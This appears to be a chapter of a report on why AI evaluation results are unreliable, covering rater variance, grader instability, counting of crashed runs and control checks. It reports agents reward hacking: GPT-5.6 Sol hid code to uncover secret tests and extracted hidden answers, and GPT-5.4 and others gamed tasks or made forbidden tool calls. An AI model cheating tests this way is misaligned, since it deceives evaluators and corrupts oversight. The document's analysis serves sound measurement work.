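| Original study | What people judged | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues, 2020 | Whether explanations of fact-checks covered the key points | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Feng and colleagues, 2021 | How informative summaries of meetings were | Near zero | Strongly positive |
| Puduppully and Lapata, 2021 | Grammar, coherence and repetition in basketball reports | Strongly positive | Negative |

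If only one team had repeated each study, readers would have concluded that the original was highly reproducible or that it was worthless, depending on the team.

The perfect correlation in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study compared only three sets of explanations. Three items can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would have a one-in-six chance of matching the original order. The disagreement in the last row is harder to attribute to chance, because the original study compared ten sources of text on 20 summaries each. Its raters ranked the reports generated from a fixed template last, while raters in one repeat ranked them first. This could have happened because the raters understood the criteria differently or because somebody reversed a scale while processing the data, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

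Processing errors are a real possibility in this field. The original responses from the fact-checking study survive, but the program that turned them into scores does not. The two teams rewrote it and got different scores from the same responses, before any new rater had judged anything. Huidrom and Belz got slightly different scores again.

Huidrom and Belz propose using panels of language models to decide which repeat to believe. In all three cases, the panels' results agreed with the original study and the repeat that matched it. For the meeting summaries, nine panels correlated at 0.89 or more with the original, the matching repeat and one another. But each panel combined four of the same six models, so any two panels shared at least two models and were unlikely to disagree much. For the fact-checks, two panels had correlations of 0.01 and −0.25 with the rejected repeat. These show an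 absence of agreement, but the argument depends on strong disagreement.

The method is still useful for finding a repeat worth examining, but it can't show that the raters in that repeat judged badly. They may have applied a reasonable standard that differs from those used by the other raters and in the models.

### More raters or more items

An operator who wants a steadier score can collect more ratings of each output or have people rate more outputs. Pandita and Welty (2026) study the trade-off between these options in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They note that evaluators typically collect only three to five ratings per item and do not record who gave each one. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a low rating came from a bad answer or a strict rater.

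Pandita and Welty use datasets that have many ratings per item and identify the raters. Their method, a multi-level bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data while modelling how individual raters behave. They use it to estimate how many items and ratings an experiment needs to reach statistical significance.

A simplified calculation shows why the identity of the raters matters. If every rater does an equal share of the work, the variance of a model's average score is roughly:

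variance = item variance / items + rater variance / raters + remaining variance / ratings

In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 100, and the standard deviations are 40 for items, 6 for raters' general leniency and 30 for everything else.

| Items | Ratings per item | Raters in total | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 3.0 |
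| 500 | 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 2,500 | 2.1 |

Doubling the number of items hardly helps, because the same five people still grade everything. Spreading the original 2,500 ratings over 50 people helps most, even though each item still gets five ratings. If a paper reports only "five ratings per item", readers can't tell whether it used the design in the first row or the last.

Fifty raters are harder to train than five, so more variance may remain after training. If the same people grade both models in a comparison, their general leniency cancels out.

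### When a tester finds no failure

In red-teaming, people probe a model to see whether they can make it fail. The tester decides what to try next, so her choices affect the test throughout. Others can examine any failure she finds, but if she finds none, either the model is robust or she didn't try the right thing.

Suppose a model has a serious weakness that an expert has a 20% chance of finding in any one hour, and a beginner a 2% chance. If the hours are independent, the chance that each of them finds nothing in ten hours is:

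expert: 0.80¹⁰ = 0.11

beginner: 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

If half of all such models have the weakness, the probability that this one has it falls from 50% to about 10% when an expert finds nothing in a day of testing, but only to 45% when a beginner finds nothing, even though both would write "no failure found after ten hours".

In practice, the hours are not independent, because testers run out of ideas. A second tester with other skills may then add more than another week from the first. The multilingual exercise suggests how much the choice of approach can matter, although its testers worked from a fixed list of prompts instead of improvising. Vij and colleagues report that, in French, both models behaved acceptably in over 90% of cases against one type of attack but in only 20% against another. A tester who knew only the first type would have judged the models fairly safe.

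Whether an attack worked also depended on the language. Of the attack prompts that the Korean team analysed, 127 worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. A tester who used only English would have missed the 98 that worked only in Korean.

A claim that red-teamers found nothing should come with the number of testers and hours, the testers' experience and languages, the kinds of attack they tried and the access they had. It should also define what counts as a failure of the system, since two testers who get the same borderline output may disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

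### Trials with human participants

Some evaluations measure people instead of models. To learn whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, researchers can randomly assign participants to work with or without it and compare how many succeed. Staff must instruct the participants, make sure each group works as intended, and score the results.

Hong and others ran a biology trial of this kind in 2026 with 153 participants. In an invented trial of the same size, suppose that 40% of people succeed without AI and 60% with it. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 8 points, so the researchers have a good chance of detecting the 20-point gain. The procedure can shrink that gain in several ways:

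| What happens | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the procedure | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Half of the AI group never uses the AI | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| In addition, a quarter of the other group uses AI secretly | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

A difference of 5 or 10 points would probably not be statistically significant, and the researchers might report no evidence of a benefit. That could be fair if they wanted to know what happens when people merely have access to AI, but it would be misleading as an estimate of how much AI helps those who use it.

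When some participants don't follow the procedure, the researchers should still compare the groups as originally assigned, and report how much each group used AI so that readers can judge what the comparison means. Comparing only the participants who followed the procedure could be misleading, because those who chose to use the AI may have been more motivated and might have done better even without it.

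Instruction from staff can bias the result in either direction. If staff teach the AI group how to ask good questions, the trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the lesson. If they help anyone who gets stuck, they may give participants without AI the same advice the AI would have given, which narrows the gap between the groups.

Scoring errors can shrink the measured difference between groups even when they are equally common in both. Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 40%. If scorers wrongly fail 10% of the successes and wrongly pass 10% of the failures, the expected rates become 58% and 42%, and the difference falls from 20 points to 16. If scorers know who had the AI, their expectations can also create a difference where none exists. They should therefore use criteria that the researchers fixed in advance, and they should not know which group each participant was in.

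### When averaging hides the result

Pandita and Welty describe raters' biases and subjective opinions as variance that evaluators have to overcome. That is right when a question has a correct answer that raters sometimes miss. For example, if one of five graders overlooks the line where an agent sends the money, a majority vote will usually correct the mistake.

Averaging ratings is wrong when the raters disagree because they value different things. Suppose ten people rate how acceptable two jokes are, from 1 to 5. All ten give the first joke a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both jokes average 3, and collecting more ratings would only make that average more precise. If the five who gave the second joke a 1 belong to the group it mocks, the average hides the most important finding, which is that members of that group found the joke unacceptable.

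Averaging scores is also a mistake when graders have answered different questions. The request about *The Waste Land* is harmless under Canadian law but a problem under British law, so a score halfway between would be wrong in both countries. The operator has to choose a country or report both verdicts.

Final labels also hide disagreement between annotators when a senior person settles each dispute. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 model outputs, some of them twice, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. A model grader's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.64. It rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as smaller disagreements. The paper infers that many of the differences came from borderline cases, but the rise is small. Disagreement among the annotators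 on those outputs would be better evidence, but a single final label doesn't record it.

Showing graders each other's reasons after they have marked independently can help distinguish slips from differences in judgement. A grader who missed a line in the log will usually change her mark when somebody points it out. If she has read the line and still thinks the harm is minor, she disagrees about the judgement, and another reminder won't change her mark. The operator can then correct the slips, publish how the remaining verdicts split and, if the groups of graders are large enough for a meaningful comparison, report which groups gave which verdicts.

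## Automatic grading and the counting of failed runs

Nobody can read every log of a test with thousands of runs, so software does most of the grading. A published score comes out of three stages:

1. A grader, which may be a program or a language model, decides whether each output succeeds.
2. A rule settles what happens to runs that crashed, ran out of time or broke the rules of the test.
3. A formula combines the outcomes into one number.

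The last two stages make up the counting rule. METR has had trouble at every stage of estimating how long a task AI agents can complete. A bug in a grading program led METR to understate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) explains that correcting a mistake in the formula lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An operator who finds an odd score therefore has to check each stage separately.

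### Programs that reject correct answers

Kirgis and colleagues collected two cases in which a grading program understated a strong model's performance. Citing a post on X by METR, they report that a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task sources, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Citing another post, by Kapoor of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they report that overly strict tolerances on CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

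The 17% is a difference in percentage points, or roughly eight of the 45 tasks. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the automatic score as 77.78%, or 35 tasks, and the news site Aigazine reports that human reviewers raised it to 95%.

Kirgis and colleagues don't say what the 16% is a percentage of. If Sonnet 4.5 really solved half of the tasks, a shortfall of 16% of the true score would give a score of 42%, and a shortfall of 16 percentage points would give 34%. METR also publishes results in hours, so the figure could instead refer to a time horizon. It shows that the bug mattered, but it is too ambiguous to use for correcting a score.

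CORE-Bench's tolerances show how a reasonable rule can fail. The results that agents must reproduce can vary slightly from run to run, so the test's designers ran each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula is:

interval = *m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

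Suppose the three runs give 0.812, 0.813 and 0.814. Then *s* is 0.001, and the program accepts answers from 0.808 to 0.818. But if all three runs give 0.813, *s* is zero and the program accepts only 0.813. An agent that does the task correctly but gets 0.812 because it installed a newer version of a library will fail.

When a grading program rejects correct answers, the fault is hard to notice while agents are weak. If the program always rejects the correct answer on eight of 45 tasks, no agent can score above 82%, but nobody will suspect this limit when the best agent scores 51%. The team corrected the grading only after the much stronger run with Claude Code.

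Correcting only the best result makes comparisons unfair. Aigazine compares Opus 4.5's corrected score of 95% with Opus 4.1's automatic score of 42%, a gap of 53 points. The gap between the two models' automatic scores is only 36 points. The automatic grader may also have marked some of Opus 4.1's correct answers as failures.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later reviewed CORE-Bench's logs more thoroughly. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports 15 task-level errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts that an agent could exploit. Reviewing only failed runs would tend to miss the shortcuts, because an agent that uses one successfully passes the task.

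A grader can also be too lenient if it reads too little of the log. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published records of GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely. In 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe, the agent had made a forbidden tool call.

### Why temperature zero does not fix a verdict

When a language model does the grading, the same output can pass on one run and fail on the next. Many operators assume that setting the grader's temperature to zero prevents this. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this assumption on aisev, the open-source evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

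The code called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. In an experiment of 690 calls to models from two providers, Tamba ran the same grading 20 times and found that verdicts on borderline answers disagreed up to about 50% of the time, the rate expected from coin tosses. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement, but one or two of seven borderline answers still received different verdicts, even when Tamba forced the grader to choose its most probable token at every step. Operators can't use this partial remedy with some newer graders, because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting.

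*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) attributes part of this instability to randomness in the inference software, which also made agents vary at temperature zero. It adds that a tiny disturbance can change a verdict only if the grader rated the two choices almost equally. A changed verdict may therefore be a reasonable sign that the case is close. The paper recommends repeating the grading and averaging the results.

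Tamba's seven answers were borderline, so they don't show how much a total score would move. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, of which 20 are borderline and each have a 50% chance of passing. The standard deviation of the total is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 answers, which is only 0.2 percentage points. But if a company decides whether to release a model based on the verdict on one of those 20 answers, a single run of the grader is nearly useless. Tamba recommends that evaluation software report, alongside the score, how often the grader's verdict on the same answer changes between runs.

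Averages can stay stable even when individual marks vary widely. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a model grade 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of each answer's five marks averaged 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Yet the correlation between the average marks and the answers' known levels of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) stayed at about 0.88. The answers were fairly easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels, and closely matched answers would be a harder test.

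### The same grader five days later

Repeating the grading within one afternoon may not reveal how much the grader's judgments change between sessions. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026), in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, used language models to grade 17 slide presentations for investment bankers on a scale of 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet gave one version of the presentations an average of 86.8 and judged five of them ready to send. Five days later, it gave the same files an average of 73.8 and judged none of them ready.

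Gibert and colleagues could not identify the cause of this 13-point drop. The settings, the tools available to the grader and the version of the model behind the name may all have changed. An operator who records only "graded by Claude Sonnet" has therefore not given others enough information to reproduce the marks.

The drop could easily have exaggerated the improvement in the next round. Gibert and colleagues were improving the presentations in rounds, and the files above came from the fifth. Claude Opus gave that round an average of 75.0. Only the earlier Sonnet set-up graded the sixth round, and it gave an average of 89.4. Comparing these two figures would suggest an improvement of 14 points, but the improvement was less than three points when the earlier Sonnet set-up graded both rounds.

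Smaller shifts appeared even when two passes ran at the same time. Each grading session covered three to five presentations. When Opus graded identical files twice in the seventh round, the average for the five credit presentations rose by 5.6 points, while the averages for the other three groups changed by 1.2 points or less. In the eighth round, a different group shifted most. Presentations graded together seem to share an error, so Gibert and colleagues estimate that a change of up to about 3.2 points in the overall average could be noise, compared with 1.9 if the errors were independent. The larger figure is a rough guide because they base it on only two repeats.

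The choice of model mattered more. On the seventh-round presentations, Sonnet's average mark was 75.5 and that of Qwen3.8-27B was 93.4. A generalizability analysis with eight graders attributed 59% of the variance to the graders, 14% to the presentations, and 27% to interaction and other error. With five graders, the coefficients are:

for ranking presentations: 14 / (14 + 27/5) = 0.72

for judging a presentation against a fixed mark: 14 / (14 + (59 + 27)/5) = 0.45

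The second coefficient is lower because it includes the graders' general leniency, which does not affect a ranking. Five graders can therefore give a passable ranking without establishing whether any presentation deserves an 80.

The broad conclusion that the presentations improved was much better supported. All eight graders gave the seventh round a higher average than the first, by 5.6 to 13.9 points. Opus's higher scores are weak evidence because its comments had guided the changes, but scores from graders in five other model families, which had no part in the development, also rose by at least 7 points.

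### Answer order and agreement by chance

The grader's prompt includes the instructions, the rubric and the answers. Rewording the instructions can reverse a verdict, as the studies of judge prompts showed, and so can reordering the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model graders at temperature zero, showing them pairs of answers in both orders. A grader with no position preference would choose the first answer 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away and Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away.

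Both biased graders had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so an operator who only repeated the grading would have found them very consistent. Swapping the order of the answers reveals the bias, much as masking does in a hearing test. Length was much less of a problem. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, although earlier studies had found a strong preference for long answers.

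Operators usually validate a model grader by counting how often it agrees with people, without correcting for agreement by chance. The table gives this raw agreement for three of the graders on three sets of human-labelled answers, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) | 95.6% (0.90) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) | 89.2% (0.77) |
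| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.41) | 64.5% (0.29) | 82.9% (0.62) |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every grader. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to correcting for chance, but that correction probably explains only part of it. If people preferred each answer equally often and there were no ties, agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70, well above the 0.51 in the table. The raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap may come from disagreement about ties.

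The differences between the columns matter more to an operator choosing a grader. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which compares graders' choices with experts' preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which compares them with objectively correct answers. A grader that predicts people's preferences well may be bad at checking mathematics. The operator therefore needs to validate the grader with her own rubric, on answers like those in her own test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that generates such validation tests for any combination of model and rubric.

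### What happens to a crashed run

Suppose an operator runs an agent 100 times and gets 60 successes, 30 failures and 10 crashes. Even if every verdict is correct, the score depends on how she handles the crashes.

| Treatment of the ten crashes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 90 | 66.7% |
| Run them again until they finish | (60 + new successes) / 100 | 60% to 70% |

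A rival agent with 63 successes and 37 failures would win under the first rule and lose under the second. Leaving out the crashes assumes that those runs would have succeeded as often as the others. In Anthropic's memory experiment they probably would not have, because most of the agents whose containers crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. If only two of the ten crashed runs succeed when the operator repeats them, the score is 62%, which is closer to the first rule's result than to the second's.

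How to count a crashed run depends on what caused the crash and what the test is meant to measure. If the provider's server went down, the crash had nothing to do with the agent, and the operator should repeat the run. If the agent filled the memory with data it didn't need, the agent caused the crash, and someone who wants to know whether it can do the job on an ordinary computer should count a failure. In either case, a reader who sees "10 crashes" beside the score can calculate the range of possible scores.

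Readers rarely get that number from the software. None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues audited reported how many runs had failed, stopped with an error or been skipped beside the main score. They sorted the code into 51 entries, because one package handled failures in two ways:

| What the code does with failures | Entries |
|---|---|
| Drops them, with no visible count | 31 |
| Silently includes them in the score | 11 |
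| Records them somewhere other than beside the score | 9 |

In the invented case, code that drops the crashes would report 66.7%, and code that counts them as ordinary failures would report 60%. A reader could take either figure for a complete result.

Some packages give the model a score even when the grader fails. OpenAI Evals assigns a fixed score to some invalid replies from a model grader. Verifiers, a package for training models, gives a zero when the scoring function crashes. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer.

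The audit covers what the code does, not how often runs fail in practice. A careful operator can still count the failures in the logs and publish the total, but she has to think of doing so, because none of these packages shows her the number.

Masters and colleagues also measured how much the rules matter by rescoring saved outputs. The largest change, 20.9 percentage points, was on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, where the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On tau-bench, the test of customer-service agents, switching to a different grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither MLE-Bench definition is necessarily wrong, but a reader can't compare two pass rates without knowing which definition each operator used.

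Rules also affect measurements of cost. The same request to an Anthropic model can appear to use twice as many tokens under one accounting convention as under another, because the conventions count tokens cached from earlier requests differently. One agent may therefore look cheaper than another only because its operator counted tokens differently.

### Formulas that magnify a grading fault

Operators often run each task several times, and they can combine the results in different ways. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a certain task on each of five independent attempts:

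| What the formula measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.8 | 80% |
| Chance of at least one success in five | 1 − 0.2⁵ | 99.97% |
| Chance of five successes in five | 0.8⁵ | 33% |

All three can be useful. Someone worried about hackers may care about a single success, because an attacker can keep trying. An airline wants an agent that handles a request correctly every time.

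The strictest formula, which requires all runs to succeed, also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct runs at random, a perfect agent's average score falls to 95%, but its chance of five recorded successes in five runs falls to 0.95⁵, or 77%.

Kirgis and colleagues used the five-in-five formula on tau-bench's 50 airline tasks and found that many of the failures were not the agents' fault. They judged 25 tasks faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents must have averaged only 1.6% on the excluded tasks.

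The corrected score is probably closer to what the agents can do, but the method could only raise scores. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents almost always failed, and they instructed the model graders in the rubric to ignore any run that had passed. They checked every task by hand, which should have prevented them from removing tasks that were merely hard. But they would have kept any task that agents passed without deserving to.

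Other reviewers would have removed different tasks. A team at Amazon had separately judged 24 of the 50 tasks faulty, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 tasks. Two model graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the same written rubric and flagged 35 and 33 tasks. They agreed on 40 of the 50, but since both flagged most tasks, they would have agreed on about 28 by chance (kappa = 0.54). An operator who let either model choose which tasks to exclude would have discarded about two-thirds of the test.

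### Runs in which the agent cheated

Deciding how to count a run is hardest when the agent got the right result in a forbidden way. For its time horizons, METR treats this as cheating, or reward hacking, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. On one test task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about a secret set of tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

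METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how such runs enter an estimate. METR runs an agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the time a human expert needs for the task. In its simplest form, the curve is:

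ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the human time at which *p* is one half. An invented example shows how sensitive it can be. An agent solves 80% of two-hour tasks. On 32-hour tasks, it solves 20% honestly, fails 40% and cheats on the remaining 40%. Fitting the curve to these two points gives:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate on 32-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
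|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 33% | 13 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60% | 101 hours |

The last figure is more than three times as long as the longest task. It depends on the assumption that the curve keeps the same shape where there are no data.

OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 dropped from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

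For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published the results of all three treatments in June 2026:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR wrote in January 2026 that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

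Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules. This may understate what the model could do, since a model that cheats might also have found an honest solution, as most did when Dan and colleagues blocked access to published repairs. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means, so skill at attacking the test counts as skill at software engineering. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would otherwise have done about as well on them as on its other runs, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats when it is stuck.

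METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. All of them depend on how well the reviewers detected cheating, because a cheating run that they miss counts as a success under every rule. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another operator might have had different runs to classify.

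METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so 71 and 270 hours cannot be treated as precise estimates. Much of the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate also lies above 16 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval for the resulting estimate extends to 11,400 hours.

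METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, but it relied on other evidence, citing the long-term trend and scores on other tests that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The judgement may well be right, but readers can't check it from the time-horizon runs alone.

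## Checks that catch execution errors

Some execution errors give no warning, so an operator has to look for them. She can run a case whose result she already knows, try a few items before the full test, compare her score with a published one, count errors, read the logs, or ask a second team to repeat the test. These checks find different errors, and several of them can miss the same error.

### Control runs that can fail

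A control run is useful only if the error the operator is worried about would change its result. Testing a person with good hearing in both ears can't reveal that an audiologist never masks the other ear, and running a short, easy problem can't reveal that an output limit is too low for long answers.

An AI test needs at least two controls, one that should pass every task and one that should fail every task. For the first, the operator can feed the reference solutions through her software as if a model had written them, or run a model that she knows can solve the tasks. Any failure is then a false failure. For the second, she can run an agent that does nothing, so any success is a false success. The table shows how many of 100 invented tasks each control would pass under four graders.

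| Grader | Reference solutions | Agent that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 100 | 0 |
| Rejects some correct answers | 92 | 0 |
| Passes everything | 100 | 100 |
| Fails everything | 0 | 0 |

The operator needs both the reference solutions and the idle agent to check the grader, because a grader that passes everything would look perfect on the reference solutions alone, as would one that fails everything on the idle agent alone.

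A sensible grading rule can produce false successes. Suppose a customer-service test has 50 tasks, and in 15 of them the customer demands a refund that company policy forbids. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state. An agent that never replies leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all 15 tasks and scores 30%. If the operator doesn't run this silent agent as a control, she might take another agent's 35% as evidence of some skill with customers. She could fix the rule by also requiring the agent to tell the customer that it can't give the refund.

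Some faults get past both controls. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied problem reports from 57 evaluation harnesses and describe one such fault in Hugging Face's Evaluate software. The software was supposed to measure how well a model marks an object in an image, by dividing the area where the marking and the object overlap by the total area that either covers. Instead, it divided by the area of the object alone. Suppose an image has 100 squares and a cat fills 20 of them:

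| Squares the model marks | Correct score | Score with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 with the cat | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 |
| None | 0/20 = 0 | 0/20 = 0 |
| All 100 | 20/100 = 0.2 | 20/20 = 1 |

Only a control that marks too much exposes the bug. The software's scores looked plausible until a user compared them with another program's.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend metamorphic tests, in which the operator changes the input in a known way and checks how the score changes, without needing to know the correct score. For example, if a model marks extra squares that don't show the cat, its score should fall, whatever the image.

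Controls can miss errors that affect only the model under test, such as the stopping-rule error in RedSage-Bench. The operator can reduce this risk by making the control outputs resemble the tested model's, for example by putting long reasoning before each reference answer.

### Trial runs and published scores

In a trial run, the operator tests a few items and reads the outputs before she pays for the full test. This catches errors that affect every item, such as an answer format that the parser doesn't recognise, but often misses rarer ones. If a fault affects 5% of items, a trial of five items has only a 23% chance of including an affected one. The operator would need about 60 items for a 95% chance. A small trial also can't show what happens when a provider receives thousands of requests and starts to reject some.

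The network of institutes behind the November 2024 trial is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to the UK institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026). *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators who run automated tests to alternate small debugging runs with larger ones until they trust the set-up.

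The network also recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. An operator who rewords a prompt until it does well on certain questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, so they no longer give a fair score. But on a small test, the division makes the final score less precise. GPQA-Diamond would have only 40 to 59 of its 198 questions left for the final score, which would raise the standard error from 3 points to about 6. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. An operator who chooses her set-up in advance and doesn't adjust it can use nearly all the questions for the final score.

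Comparing results with published scores can catch errors that affect the whole test. Zhao and colleagues report that lm-evaluation-harness gave Llama-3.1-8B ROUGE-L scores near 1.0 for summarising long documents. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of a summary matches that of a reference summary, so a score near 1.0 would mean that this small model had reproduced the references almost word for word. A user found the bug by comparing the scores with published results.

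The network suggests using the exploratory items for this comparison, to detect when a provider is serving a model badly. Five items can reveal only a large fault, because three correct answers out of five are compatible with a true score anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A full run, ideally on an older model that several teams have tested, is much more informative.

*Evaluation Cards* reports that only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations in its database, so a second party's score can be hard to find for comparison. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to look for a difference in set-up, but it doesn't show which team made a mistake.

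A match with a published score can also be misleading. In 2023, an operator who ran LLaMA-65B through the early version of EleutherAI's harness would have got 48.8, the same score as on the Open LLM Leaderboard. She might have concluded that her set-up was right, although both scores came from the same unusual way of choosing an answer.

Operators who compare their results with published scores are also tempted to investigate only disappointing results, which turns random variation into bias, as with the scientists who blamed their methods mainly when results surprised them. Operators can guard against this by deciding beforehand how large a gap in either direction they will investigate, and by checking a few results that match the published scores. The network describes a stricter version, preregistration, in which a team reviews and approves its experiments, and even drafts of its reports,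 before it starts work with the model. That limits the team's freedom to change the rules after seeing the score, but the team still has to look for mistakes in results it likes.

### Error counts beside the score

If an operator publishes the number of cut-off answers and failed requests with the score, readers can calculate how much higher the score could have been, as with the ten crashed runs in the earlier example.

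Error counts include only the problems that the software detects. If a parser takes the wrong number from an answer, the software records an ordinary wrong answer, and the error count stays at zero. Even counts that software could easily produce are rarely shown. None of the 50 repositories that Masters and colleagues audited showed failed runs beside the main score.

### Reading the logs of tau-Bench Airline

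Log review can find errors that the software doesn't recognise, because a person or a language model reads what happened in each run. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the research organisation Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing Python packages that the agent's set-up lacked. From the scores alone, the effect of the missing packages had looked like a lack of skill.

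Their own review of tau-Bench Airline shows the method in more detail. In this test, an agent talks to a customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow an airline's written policy. Another language model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues had logs from 13 models and worked as follows:

1. They looked for tasks that the agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. The second pattern is suspicious because better agents should do better on a task that is merely hard.
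2. They wrote a rubric for deciding whether the agent or the test had caused a failure. It asks first whether the agent broke the policy, then whether it reasonably followed the customer's instructions. Only if the agent did nothing wrong on either count does the reviewer consider a fault in the test.
3. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt, the log, the agent's submission and the expected answer, and had each model apply the rubric and cite its evidence.
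4. They checked every task by hand.

Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 tasks faulty, and in three of them the simulated customer did not behave as the task intended. One booked a new flight, one confused the direction of a flight, and one cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. An agent that served such a customer correctly would still fail, because the expected answer was based on a different conversation. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these errors to ambiguous instructions, but another model might have understood the same instructions, so the operator's choice of model for the customer could also matter.

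Most of the other faults were defects in the tasks themselves. Several expected answers required the agent to cancel a booking against policy. In two tasks, the grader rejected correct actions because of data type errors. One tool meant to upgrade a passenger's cabin changed only the price. Every operator who runs these tasks unchanged will get the same faults, however carefully she works. Log review finds both these defects and execution errors. An operator can rerun a task after an execution error, such as a customer going off script, but someone has to repair or remove a defective task.

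Excluding the 25 tasks nearly doubled the agents' average score, to 40.0%, but left only 25 others in the test. With so few tasks, the standard error of one agent's score is about 10 points when the score is near 40%, so the corrected test does not reliably show small differences between agents.

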